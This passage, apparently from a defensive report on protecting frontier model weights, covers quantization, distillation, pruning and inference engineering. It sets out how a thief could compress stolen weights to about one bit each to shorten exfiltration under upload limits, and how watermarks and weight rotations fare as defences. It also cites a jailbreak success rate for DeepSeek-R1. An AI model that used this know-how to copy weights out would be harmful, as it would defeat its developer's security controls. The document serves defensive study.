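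### Four-bit formats and models trained for them

Recent chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. The two common formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, can both represent the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The steps are finer near zero, where most weights lie. MXFP4 gives every 32 weights a common scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, which Nvidia developed, gives every 16 weights a common scale that can also take values between powers of two. Each scale takes 8 bits, so MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per weight and NVFP4 uses 4.5. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10 percent between the two formats, and reduces it to less than 1 percent with two changes to how MXFP4 is used.

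How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on its size. An Nvidia report, *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026), compares models on maths problems before and after conversion to NVFP4. The problems come from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Model | Test | Before | Rounded after training | Rounded and retrained |
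|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceReason Nemotron, 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama Nemotron Super, 49 billion | AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra, 253 billion | MATH500 | 96.6 | 96.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | MATH500 | 95.4 | 94.2 | – |

The two largest models lost about a point or less without any retraining, although DeepSeek-R1 started from 8 bits rather than 16. A frontier company, or a thief who stole its weights, can therefore probably make a good 4-bit copy of the company's biggest model with simple rounding.

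The last column shows the effect of distillation, which here trains the rounded model to reproduce the original's token probabilities. The 49-billion-parameter model needed only about 0.3 billion tokens of distillation. Ordinary further training worked less well. It reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 46.1 because it overwrote some of what the model had learned through reinforcement learning. The choice of training text mattered surprisingly little. When Xin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on programming data, its maths score still recovered to 62.0.

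Other developers prepare a model for rounding before they release it. In quantization-aware training, the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, but the program rounds them to 4 bits before each forward pass. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the rounded value. The program therefore calculates gradients as if it had not rounded and applies them to the master copy, and the model learns weights that still work after rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this method for the expert layers, which hold most of the weights. DeepSeek also used the actual 4-bit weights to generate answers during reinforcement learning, so that the model behaved in training as it would when deployed.

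According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, rounding after training often makes reasoning models much less accurate because they write such long answers. The company instead trained the model's expert layers to work with 4-bit integers, and text generation became about twice as fast. All its published scores were measured at 4 bits, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost to rounding. Willison, a software developer who follows model releases, noted that the download was 594 GB, compared with 1.03 TB for the original Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* describes a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and quantization-aware training from the start of fine-tuning. At MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight, the whole model would take about 1.5 TB, compared with 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

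### What the engineer needs to see

A quantization program reads every weight, and GPTQ changes nearly all of them, but the engineer running it doesn't need to see any of them. The engineer chooses a format, a group size and some sample text, and needs accuracy scores afterwards. All of these fit in a few kilobytes, so quantization suits the kind of audited job that could also convert checkpoints.

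The intermediate data are large and should stay inside the protected system. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, H has 100 million entries, as many as a 10,000 by 10,000 weight table. Retraining by distillation compares the full probability lists of the original and rounded models at every position. With 0.3 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, those lists would take up 60 TB at two bytes per number, so both models have to run side by side in the protected system.

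Engineers also have to decide which parts of a model to compress less. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes storing the first 30 layers in 4 bits and the last 10 in 8 bits. Xin and colleagues left the attention layers and the first and last two layers of one model at 16 bits. Engineers can make such choices from a short list of error figures. A job that tries three bit widths for each of 100 layers and returns one figure per trial produces 1.2 KB of output.

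Somebody has to review the code for a new rounding method, but researchers can develop the method on public models, as Frantar and colleagues did with OPT and BLOOM, and submit the code for review once it works. The sample data used for calibration may need more protection than the results. The Laguna developers used 128 records of AI agents working through long tasks, and if a company took such records from its customers, they could contain private code or documents.

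The engineer's work is therefore easy to restrict, but the file it produces is dangerous. The quantization job writes a complete model that is smaller than the original, runs on fewer chips, and is often made to be moved elsewhere. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes versions that Google made for mobile devices, with some weights stored in only 2 bits. Permission to run the job shouldn't include permission to export the file. The company should also record the file as a full copy of the model and require the same approvals for every transfer as it does for the original.

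If the company uses quantization-aware training, the training job can write the 4-bit version itself, so no engineer has to convert the weights afterwards. But the model in service is then small from the beginning, which removes some of the protection that its size gave it.

### Compressing a model for theft

A copy for serving customers has to run efficiently in its compressed form, whereas a thief can accept a copy that doesn't work until it has been repaired. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further this lets a thief shrink a model.

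The method cuts each layer's weights into short groups and sorts similar groups into clusters. It replaces each group with the number of its cluster, and a codebook lists one typical group for every cluster. For example, with groups of eight weights and 256 clusters, each group takes 8 bits, or one bit per weight, plus the codebook. It can also compress the remaining error in the same way, which uses more bits but loses less detail. To restore the model, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and fine-tunes them.

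Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models from Alibaba. They tested the results on MMLU, which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 percent. For comparison they used AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU, their method | MMLU, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
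| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The strongest result is for the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which scored only 1.6 percentage points below the original on MMLU. The paper reports 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. Random weights that received the same fine-tuning scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy. Some damage doesn't show up in the MMLU score. Loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means perplexity rose by about half, from 27 to 40.

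The compressed 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5, well above AQLM's 34.0 but far below the original's 70.5. It lost about half of the original's lead over guessing and did worse than the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. At the other two sizes, the new method was hardly better than AQLM, or slightly worse. Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with a billion for the smaller one. More training might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test this.

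The paper's most alarming figure is for Llama-3-70B, which it suggests a thief might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. At that rate, 80 weights share 8 bits, so each group of 80 can take only one of 256 patterns. The estimate rests on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low. Brown and colleagues did not run the compressed model on any task because they lacked the computing resources. A small error in the weights is not the same as a small error in the output, which is why GPTQ works well. The average can also be low because the weights themselves are small. If they are typically around 0.02, replacing them all with zero gives a squared error of about 0.0004 but destroys the model.

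The Qwen2-1.5B results should worry a defender more because a task score supports them. However, they come from one small model, and a thief would need enough chips to fine-tune a stolen frontier model, not just to run it. A state that could break into a frontier company could probably get those chips.

### What smaller copies do to output limits

Under an output limit, a smaller copy shortens a theft in proportion. For the earlier example of a model with 500 billion parameters, the times are as follows:

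| Copy | Size | At 400 KB an hour | At 10 GB a year | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 71 years | 25 years | 5 months |
| 1.15 bits | 72 GB | 21 years | 7 years | 6 weeks |
| 0.1 bits (no task scores) | 6 GB | 1.8 years | 7.5 months | 4 days |

The strict limits remain effective even with the kind of compression that worked on Qwen2-1.5B, but the allowance of 50 GB a month, already loose, becomes much more dangerous. RAND assumes 4-bit copies and also puts the effective size at no more than a tenth of the size in memory. For 16-bit weights, a tenth is 1.6 bits each, slightly more than the 1.15 bits that worked. If the company already stores the weights in 4 bits, a tenth would be 0.4 bits, which is less than Brown and colleagues tested on any task.

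A shorter theft also gives the defender less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so the thief gets away with a theft lasting T days with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

With the paper's value for p of 0.1 percent, a theft that takes 3,200 days succeeds only 4 percent of the time. If the thief shrinks the copy 32-fold, as the paper assumes, the theft takes 100 days and succeeds 90 percent of the time. But a 32-fold reduction means 0.5 bits per weight, and Qwen2-1.5B had already lost eight points at 0.58 bits.

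This calculation leaves out the work of compressing the weights, which the thief has to do on the company's machines before sending anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender might notice the compression. If the machines run only signed programs, the thief first has to get a compression program past that check. If the company has already made a 4-bit copy for its own use, part of the compression is already done.

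### Three defences

Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. They also tested three that change the weights themselves.

One was to make the weights harder to compress. Compression relies on regularities, so the researchers fine-tuned a small model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight table. This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A 10 percent increase would lengthen a seven-year theft to less than eight years.

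Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model computes. In attention, for example, only the product of the query and key tables matters. If a query weight is 2 and the matching key weight is 3, the program can multiply the first by 5 and divide the second by 5, and the product is still 6. It can make similar changes to whole tables by rotating them. Pieces that a thief copied at different times would then not fit together. But the thief can use the unchanged product to bring the pieces into one standard form. The researchers easily recovered a single layer this way, though relearning a whole model at once proved much harder. They conclude that the defence isn't enough by itself.

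They found watermarking the most promising of the three. A watermark is a hidden message that the owner adds by slightly changing many of the weights, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. Suppose the owner shifts each of 10,000 weights up or down by 0.06, and the weights have a typical size of 1. To read the mark, the owner multiplies each weight by +1 or −1, following the pattern, and adds up the results. The original weights mostly cancel out and contribute around 100 in either direction, while each change becomes +0.06, so together the changes contribute 600. If the owner had used the opposite pattern, the changes would contribute −600, so the sign of the sum carries one bit of the message.

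In the experiment, the 128-bit message recorded when and where the copy had been running. An error-correcting code let the owner read it even if some bits were damaged. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the coded bits were wrong, and the program recovered the full message.

That test was much gentler than the theft described in the same paper, in which the thief compresses the weights to about one bit each and then fine-tunes them on up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test used. Brown and colleagues report no test of the watermark after compression, and say they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Rounding can change a weight far more than the watermark does. These errors might cancel out over thousands of weights, as the original values do, but that would need testing. Even if the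 watermark survived, it would only show where a stolen copy came from.

### The leak of a Mistral model

In January 2024, somebody posted a link to an unknown language model, Miqu-1-70B, on the message board 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the French company Mistral's strongest open model, in most early user tests, and that only GPT-4 scored higher on one benchmark.

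Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his statement that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained that model from Meta's public Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers quickly. Mensch added that the company had distributed it "quite openly".

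Mistral had already given the customer a complete copy of the model, so nobody had to break into the company or get past an output limit. Quantization made the copy easy to pass on. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter but 35 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, and people could run such a copy at home with free software. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's Hugging Face page, one user argued that a leak can't be undone.

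The watermark didn't stop the employee from uploading the file or anyone else from using it. It could have helped Mistral confirm that the model was its own. It could also have helped identify which customer's copy had leaked, but only if each customer's copy carried a different mark. Mensch didn't explain in his statement how the watermark worked or whether it led to the employee.

A company that distributes copies could add a different mark to each as part of the export job and record who received which. With a watermark like Brown and colleagues', the owner can check a leaked file using only that file and the secret pattern, without access to the protected weights. Marks might deter customers who know about them and can be sued. But two customers who compared their copies could find the weights that differ and try to erase the marks. Mistral could have avoided this kind of leak by running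 the model on its own servers and letting customers send it requests, but customers who want to keep their data on their own machines may not accept that.

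## Distilling large models into small ones, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 makes it about four times smaller. To get a model twenty times smaller, engineers usually use distillation, which trains a separate small model, the student, to imitate the large one, the teacher. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, but the simplest distillation program loads both models side by side, so an engineer who wants to distil a protected model will probably ask for its weights.

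### How a student learns from a teacher

Both models read the same text, and at each position the training program compares their probabilities for the next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which engineers also use in parity tests:

L = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and pᵢ is the student's. *Gemma 2* (2024), on an earlier generation of Google's open models, gives the loss as −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so they train the student in the same way.

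Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.085. Its gradient for each of the student's logits is pᵢ − qᵢ, or −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the next update raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

An engineer can also generate text with the teacher and train the student on it as on any other text. This text provides only one token at each position. If the teacher picked the third token, the program treats that token's probability as 1, and the gradients are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. This update lowers the student's probability for the first token, which the teacher rates most likely. Over many texts the errors average out, because the teacher picks the first token 70 percent of the time, but the signal is much noisier.

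A student trained only on text it didn't write doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sets the penalty for a token at log p − log q. In the example, the student gets a penalty of 0.69 for choosing the third token and a reward of 0.34 for choosing the first. The post cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose 8-billion-parameter model improved from 55.0 to 74.4 percent on the AIME 2024 maths problems with 1,800 GPU hours of this training. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6 percent.

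The lab's program sends the student's text to a service and gets back one log probability per token, without ever accessing the teacher's weights. LMSYS (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the training software Miles, where the teacher runs on its own server. A security team could turn either service into a mediated tool with little change.

### Two families of students

Google trained its Gemma 3 models on a teacher model's logits. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the four models have 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Google trained them on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively. For each token, Google sampled 256 entries from the teacher's probability distribution, favouring the likelier ones, then set the rest to zero and rescaled the sampled probabilities to sum to 1. The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so each sample covered at most a thousandth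 of it.

Drawing tokens at random works better than keeping the most likely ones. If a program keeps only the top two tokens in the example, their probabilities are rescaled to 0.78 and 0.22, and the student learns to give the third a probability of zero. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student's loss was 2.34 with all the logits and 2.35 with about 12 randomly drawn tokens per position. With the 12 most likely tokens it was 2.50, worse than the 2.37 of a student trained without a teacher.

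DeepSeek used text instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, three quarters of them about maths or programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples by answering each problem several times, and the engineers kept only the correct answers. For the rest, such as writing and translation, they drew on DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. They then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on the whole set. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests).

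| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student based on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student based on Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
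| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student is one twenty-first the size of R1 and scores about 90 percent as high. It saves more memory than computation, because R1 is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Some of the student's ability came from Qwen, the model it started as. But when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no text from R1, it reached only 47.0 on AIME.

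Gemma 3's scores suggest that skills survive in a small model better than facts do. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 89.0 on a set of maths problems, ahead of the 86.5 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's closed models. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it scored 10.0 to Gemini's 24.9. (Gemini 1.5 Pro was not necessarily the teacher.)

### A petabyte of logits

Neither company's method requires reading the teacher's weights. One mediated tool could take in a text and return 256 sampled logits per token, and another could take in a maths problem and return an answer, though the two would send out very different amounts of data.

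Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, count six bytes for each stored logit, four for the token's number in the vocabulary and two for the value. At that rate, 256 logits take 1,536 bytes. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses three bytes per entry, with 17 bits for the token's number and 7 for a rounded probability. The table applies these figures to DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens and to a trillion tokens, half as many as Google used for its smallest Gemma 3 model. In the last two rows, the teacher is Qwen3-8B.

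| What leaves for each token | Bytes | 4.3 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself, or one score | about 4 | 17 GB | 4 TB |
| 12 sampled tokens, 3 bytes each | 36 | 155 GB | 36 TB |
| 256 logits, 6 bytes each | 1,536 | 6.6 TB | 1.5 PB |
| Last hidden state | 8,192 | 35 TB | 8.2 PB |
| All logits | 303,872 | 1.3 PB | 304 PB |

A teacher with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, so 1.5 PB of logits is nearly 770 times as large as the teacher. The number of tokens explains only part of this difference in size. If DeepSeek had exported 256 logits for each of its 4.3 billion tokens, the file would still have been about ten times the size of R1. Storing 12 sampled tokens instead of 256 takes 36 TB, which is still 18 times the size of the teacher.

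Any output limit strict enough to protect the teacher would therefore block logit distillation across the boundary, even though distillation does not require access to the weights. If the company widened the connection enough for 1.5 PB to leave during a three-month training run, an intruder could send the whole 2 TB model through it in less than three hours.

The logits also reveal the model's output layer, but not the layers before it. In Qwen3-8B, the output layer is a table that turns the last hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, into 151,936 logits. The table therefore limits which combinations of logits are possible, and Khanbayov and Kurban note that researchers have used this to recover output layers through queries.

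The volume of data doesn't matter if the student trains inside the protected system, next to its teacher, as a quantized model would. Only the finished student then has to leave, which for the largest Gemma 3 model is 54 GB at 16 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that would suit this arrangement. It stores only the teacher's last hidden state for each token and rebuilds the full logits when the student needs them. For Qwen3-8B, this would cut the stored data 37-fold. But the student's training program has to load the teacher's output table, so this version of distillation reads some of the weights and belongs in an audited job. DeepSeek accepted the extra work because estimates based on single tokens take less computation but can make training noisy and unstable, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains.

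Google used 6,144 chips to train the largest Gemma 3 model, and a company that trained students inside the Weight Enclave would need room for a job of that size next to the teacher. Thiergart and colleagues want the enclave to contain as little software as possible, but a team experimenting with students changes its training code all the time, and every change would need testing and signing. The company could instead carry the logits to a second enclave on encrypted disks. About fifty 30 TB disks would hold the 1.5 PB of logits, and two would hold the 36 TB version. Each disk could also hold fifteen copies of the teacher, so somebody would have to check what was on it.

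Text is much easier to export. DeepSeek's 17 GB of text would take five years to export at RAND's rate of 400 KB an hour, but only six months if it compressed to a tenth of its size, as chatbot conversations did in Rinberg and colleagues' tests. The engineers can also discard wrong answers before exporting anything. A security team might reasonably approve such a file as a single reviewed export. The file would still need protection afterwards, since Thiergart and colleagues include among a laboratory's critical assets any outputs that an adversary could use for distillation.

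An output limit can't stop a customer from doing the same thing, because customers are supposed to receive text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, and 17 GB is less than 2 percent of that. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

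### Students cut from the teacher's own weights

Some student models are made by removing parts of the teacher, which is called pruning. For its Minitron models, NVIDIA pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion parameters. Its researchers ran a small sample of text through the model, measured how strongly each part responded, and removed the parts that seemed to matter least. Pruning damages the model, so they then repaired the smaller models by distillation, with the original as the teacher. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that this took up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training a new model of the same size. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) also repairs pruned models with the teacher's logits. It avoids on-policy distillation, partly because generating new text at every step would add a lot of computation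 to repeated rounds of pruning.

A tool that returns text or logits isn't enough for pruning, because the program has to read the teacher's weights and copy many of them into the student. As with quantization, an audited job would be enough, and it would return only one importance score for each part of the model and a few test scores.

The exported file deserves more suspicion than an ordinary student model, because many of its weights began as the teacher's and retraining has only adjusted them. The smaller Minitron model has 27 percent as many parameters as its teacher. RAND suggested that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as 25 percent of a model's weights. A pruned student is more useful to a thief than a random 25 percent of the teacher's weights, because engineers have kept the most useful parts and retrained the model to repair the damage from pruning.

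### Should a student inherit the teacher's protection?

A student is easier to steal than its teacher, partly because it is smaller. At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 is 16 GB, which an intruder could send out in ten days if outgoing data were limited to 50 GB a month. Sending out R1 itself would take almost seven months. Companies also tend to deploy students in many more places. Google designed Gemma 3 to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards. It also published the model's weights, and DeepSeek published those of R1 and its students.

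The case for protecting the student as strictly as R1 is that a thief who steals the student gets most of R1's ability at maths. The thief may get even more than the published scores show, because DeepSeek fine-tuned its students only on text and expects that reinforcement learning afterwards could improve them substantially. A thief could also run either model without its external safeguards. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, prompts designed to get past its safety training produced unsafe answers 85.9 percent of the time without an external filter and 4.3 percent of the time with one. DeepSeek reports these figures for R1 rather than for the students.

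Companies also have a reason to distil from their most closely guarded model. When Google trained the same student with a small and a large teacher, the small teacher worked better for short training runs and the large one for long runs.

On the other hand, locking a student in an enclave defeats most of its purpose, which is to run cheaply in many places. Distillation also preserves some abilities much better than others. The 7-billion-parameter student of R1 solved 93 percent of the problems in an easier maths test, close to R1's 97 percent, but scored 28 points lower than R1 in programming. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* argues that releasing the models would have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger and more powerful open models were already available. That was a fair argument for Gemma 3, but it wouldn't apply to the student of an unreleased frontier model if the student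 were better than any public model.

Google also uses the rule of thumb that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about weaker ones. This works when the stronger model is safe. If the teacher is dangerous enough to need a Weight Enclave, its test results can't show that the student is harmless, and somebody has to test the student separately. Google used multiple-choice questions to test Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and found it low.

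The standard proposed by Thiergart and colleagues covers any frontier model that exceeds capability thresholds set by the organisation, wherever its abilities came from. That seems a better rule than having every student automatically inherit its teacher's protection, provided that the company protects a new student as it does the teacher until it has tested the student. The tests should include further training, since a thief could train a stolen model further. A student that stays below the thresholds could then move to ordinary servers, while one that exceeds them would have to stay in the enclave, however small it is.

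## Making inference faster and DeepSeek's serving system

Replacing a large model with a student model makes a service cheaper. Engineers can also keep the large model and speed up the programs that run it. They usually load the model, time it, change something and time it again, so losing raw access would disrupt their daily work. But most of these timings would be the same if every weight in the model were random.

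### Arithmetic, memory traffic and dummy weights

A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The engineer who writes it decides how to cut the tables into pieces that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, and in what order the arithmetic units process them.

Either arithmetic or traffic from the chip's main memory limits a kernel's speed. DeepSeek reports that its attention kernel on Nvidia's H800 chip reaches 3,000 GB a second when memory is the bottleneck and 580 trillion operations a second when arithmetic is. At those speeds, reading a 10,000 by 10,000 table of 16-bit weights takes 67 microseconds. Applying the table to one token takes only 0.34 microseconds, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. The chip has to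 read the table only once for a whole batch, so processing a hundred tokens takes hardly longer than processing one. At about 190 tokens the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and in larger batches arithmetic limits the speed.

Computation time depends on the shapes of the tensors and on the number format, not on the values in the table, because a chip multiplies 0.12 by 0.48 as fast as 7 by 3. The serving program vLLM therefore lets engineers load "dummy" weights, an option that vLLM's *Engine Arguments* describes as "mainly for profiling". With it, vLLM downloads no weights and fills every tensor with random numbers, which it also quantizes if the engineer has asked for quantization.

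Dummy weights must have the model's exact dimensions. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, some of whose tables are 18,432 numbers wide. Cutting one into 32 strips makes each strip 576 numbers wide. Chips handle these strips inefficiently because 576 is not a multiple of 128. A test with slightly different dimensions could miss this inefficiency. A company that keeps its architecture secret would therefore have to protect the machines it uses for these tests, though less strictly than it protects the weights.

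### How DeepSeek serves V3 and R1

DeepSeek described its service in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). V3 and R1 are mixtures of experts with the same architecture. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the 61 layers have 256 experts each, and every token uses eight of them plus one shared expert. Each of the 256 experts therefore processes one token in 32 on average, so a batch needs about 6,000 tokens to give each expert about 190.

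DeepSeek gets batches of this size by spreading the experts over many chips that serve one large pool of requests. Groups of 32 chips process the prompts (prefill), then groups of 144 chips generate the answers token by token (decoding). In a decoding group, each chip holds only two of a layer's ordinary experts and the shared expert, so it reads few weights at each step.

In 24 hours at the end of February 2025, the service processed 608 billion tokens of input and wrote 168 billion tokens of output. It ran on an average of 227 machines with eight chips each, which would cost $87,072 a day at $2 per chip per hour. Each machine handled about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decoding. (More than half of the input had been processed before and came from a cache.)

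At about four bytes per token, the day's answers total about 670 GB, which is also the size of the model's 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each. An output limit high enough for this service would therefore delay someone stealing the weights by about a day, which matches the estimate for OpenAI's traffic.

### Balancing the experts with 59 KB of counts

A layer isn't finished until its slowest chip is. If one expert is popular, the chip that holds it works while the others wait. Suppose three chips hold six experts, and a batch sends 240 tokens to expert A, 80 each to B, C and D, and 60 each to E and F. Even the best arrangement leaves one chip with 300 tokens. With one spare slot on each chip, the operator can add two more copies of A and one of D, and split their tokens among the copies:

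| | Without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A, E: 300 tokens | A, B, D: 200 tokens |
| Chip 2 | B, C: 160 | A, C, D: 200 |
| Chip 3 | D, F: 140 | A, E, F: 200 |

The layer now takes a third less time. DeepSeek does the same with 32 spare slots per layer. It counts the tokens each expert receives in the live service, and about every ten minutes a program works out which experts to duplicate and where to put them. LMSYS rebuilt the system with the open serving program SGLang and found that balancing made prefill 1.49 times as fast and decoding 2.54 times as fast. LMSYS computed the arrangement from the same kind of text it tested on, so a live service with shifting traffic would probably gain less.

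The balancing program takes only the counts as input. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 × 256 = 14,848 of them, or 59 KB at four bytes each. Sending them out every ten minutes would use 356 KB an hour, just under the 400 KB an hour that RAND's output-limited server allows. Engineers usually don't need to send them out, because the program can run next to the model and they need only an occasional sample to improve it.

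Carrying out the decision does involve weights. Each expert in a layer has about 44 million weights, so refilling all the spare slots means copying up to 82 GB at 8 bits per weight. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a version that fetches the chosen experts in advance and loads them into the spare slots in the background. Such a loader is a fixed program that doesn't need to reveal any weights to anyone. However, it should accept only slot numbers on approved chips, because someone could use a loader that writes to any address to copy the weights in bulk.

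Newer balancers react much faster. *vExpert* (2026) measures balance as a ratio that reaches 1 when the load is perfectly even. When the load shifted quickly, periodic rebalancing raised this ratio only from 0.43 to 0.49 at best, while the new method kept it at 0.76. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that throughput rose by 0.8 to 7.3 percent with a method that decides for each layer which copy of an expert should take which tokens. These decisions have to happen on the chips. To study them outside the protected system, an engineer would need to export more than 4 GB an hour for a full set of counts at perhaps twenty steps a second, so the analysis would have to run inside the system or use only a few seconds of data.

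### Expert load depends on training

The counts can't come from dummy weights, because a model learns to prefer certain experts during training. In *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran five open mixture-of-experts models on Wikipedia articles, random tokens and several kinds of text in between. They measured imbalance between chips with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every chip gets the same number of tokens and close to 1 if one chip gets them all. Random tokens overstated the imbalance in every model, by a factor of up to 2.35. For one model, the coefficient was 0.235 with random tokens and 0.105 with real text. An engineer who planned for the first figure would expect the busiest chip to get twice the average load, but with real text it gets about 30 percent more than average.

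Making the random tokens resemble real text more closely didn't help. Drawing common tokens more often, as in real language, produced an imbalance up to 3.9 times that of real text. Shuffling the words of real articles worked no better than using random tokens. Another public model is also a poor substitute, because the busiest expert received about 14 times the average load in one model and 31 times in another.

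A list of counts works much better. vLLM already has a *Token-to-Expert Routing Simulator*, which ignores the model's choice of experts and draws them from a chosen distribution. The developer minosfuture (2025) submitted it to spread tokens evenly in benchmarks, but engineers can add their own rules. With a rule that draws experts in proportion to the 14,848 real counts, a model with dummy weights would show roughly the right load, though it would not reproduce how much single batches differ from the ten-minute average.

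### Drafted tokens and how many the model accepts

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. As long as memory traffic is the bottleneck, checking four tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. The program accepts a drafted token x if

u · q(x) ≤ p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are the drafter's and the large model's probabilities for it, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the drafter gives a token 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.3, it survives 60 percent of the time. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens that the drafter had rated too low. This makes the final text follow exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

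The gain depends on how often the two models agree. If each of three drafted tokens has an 80 percent chance of acceptance once the ones before it have passed, a pass yields on average

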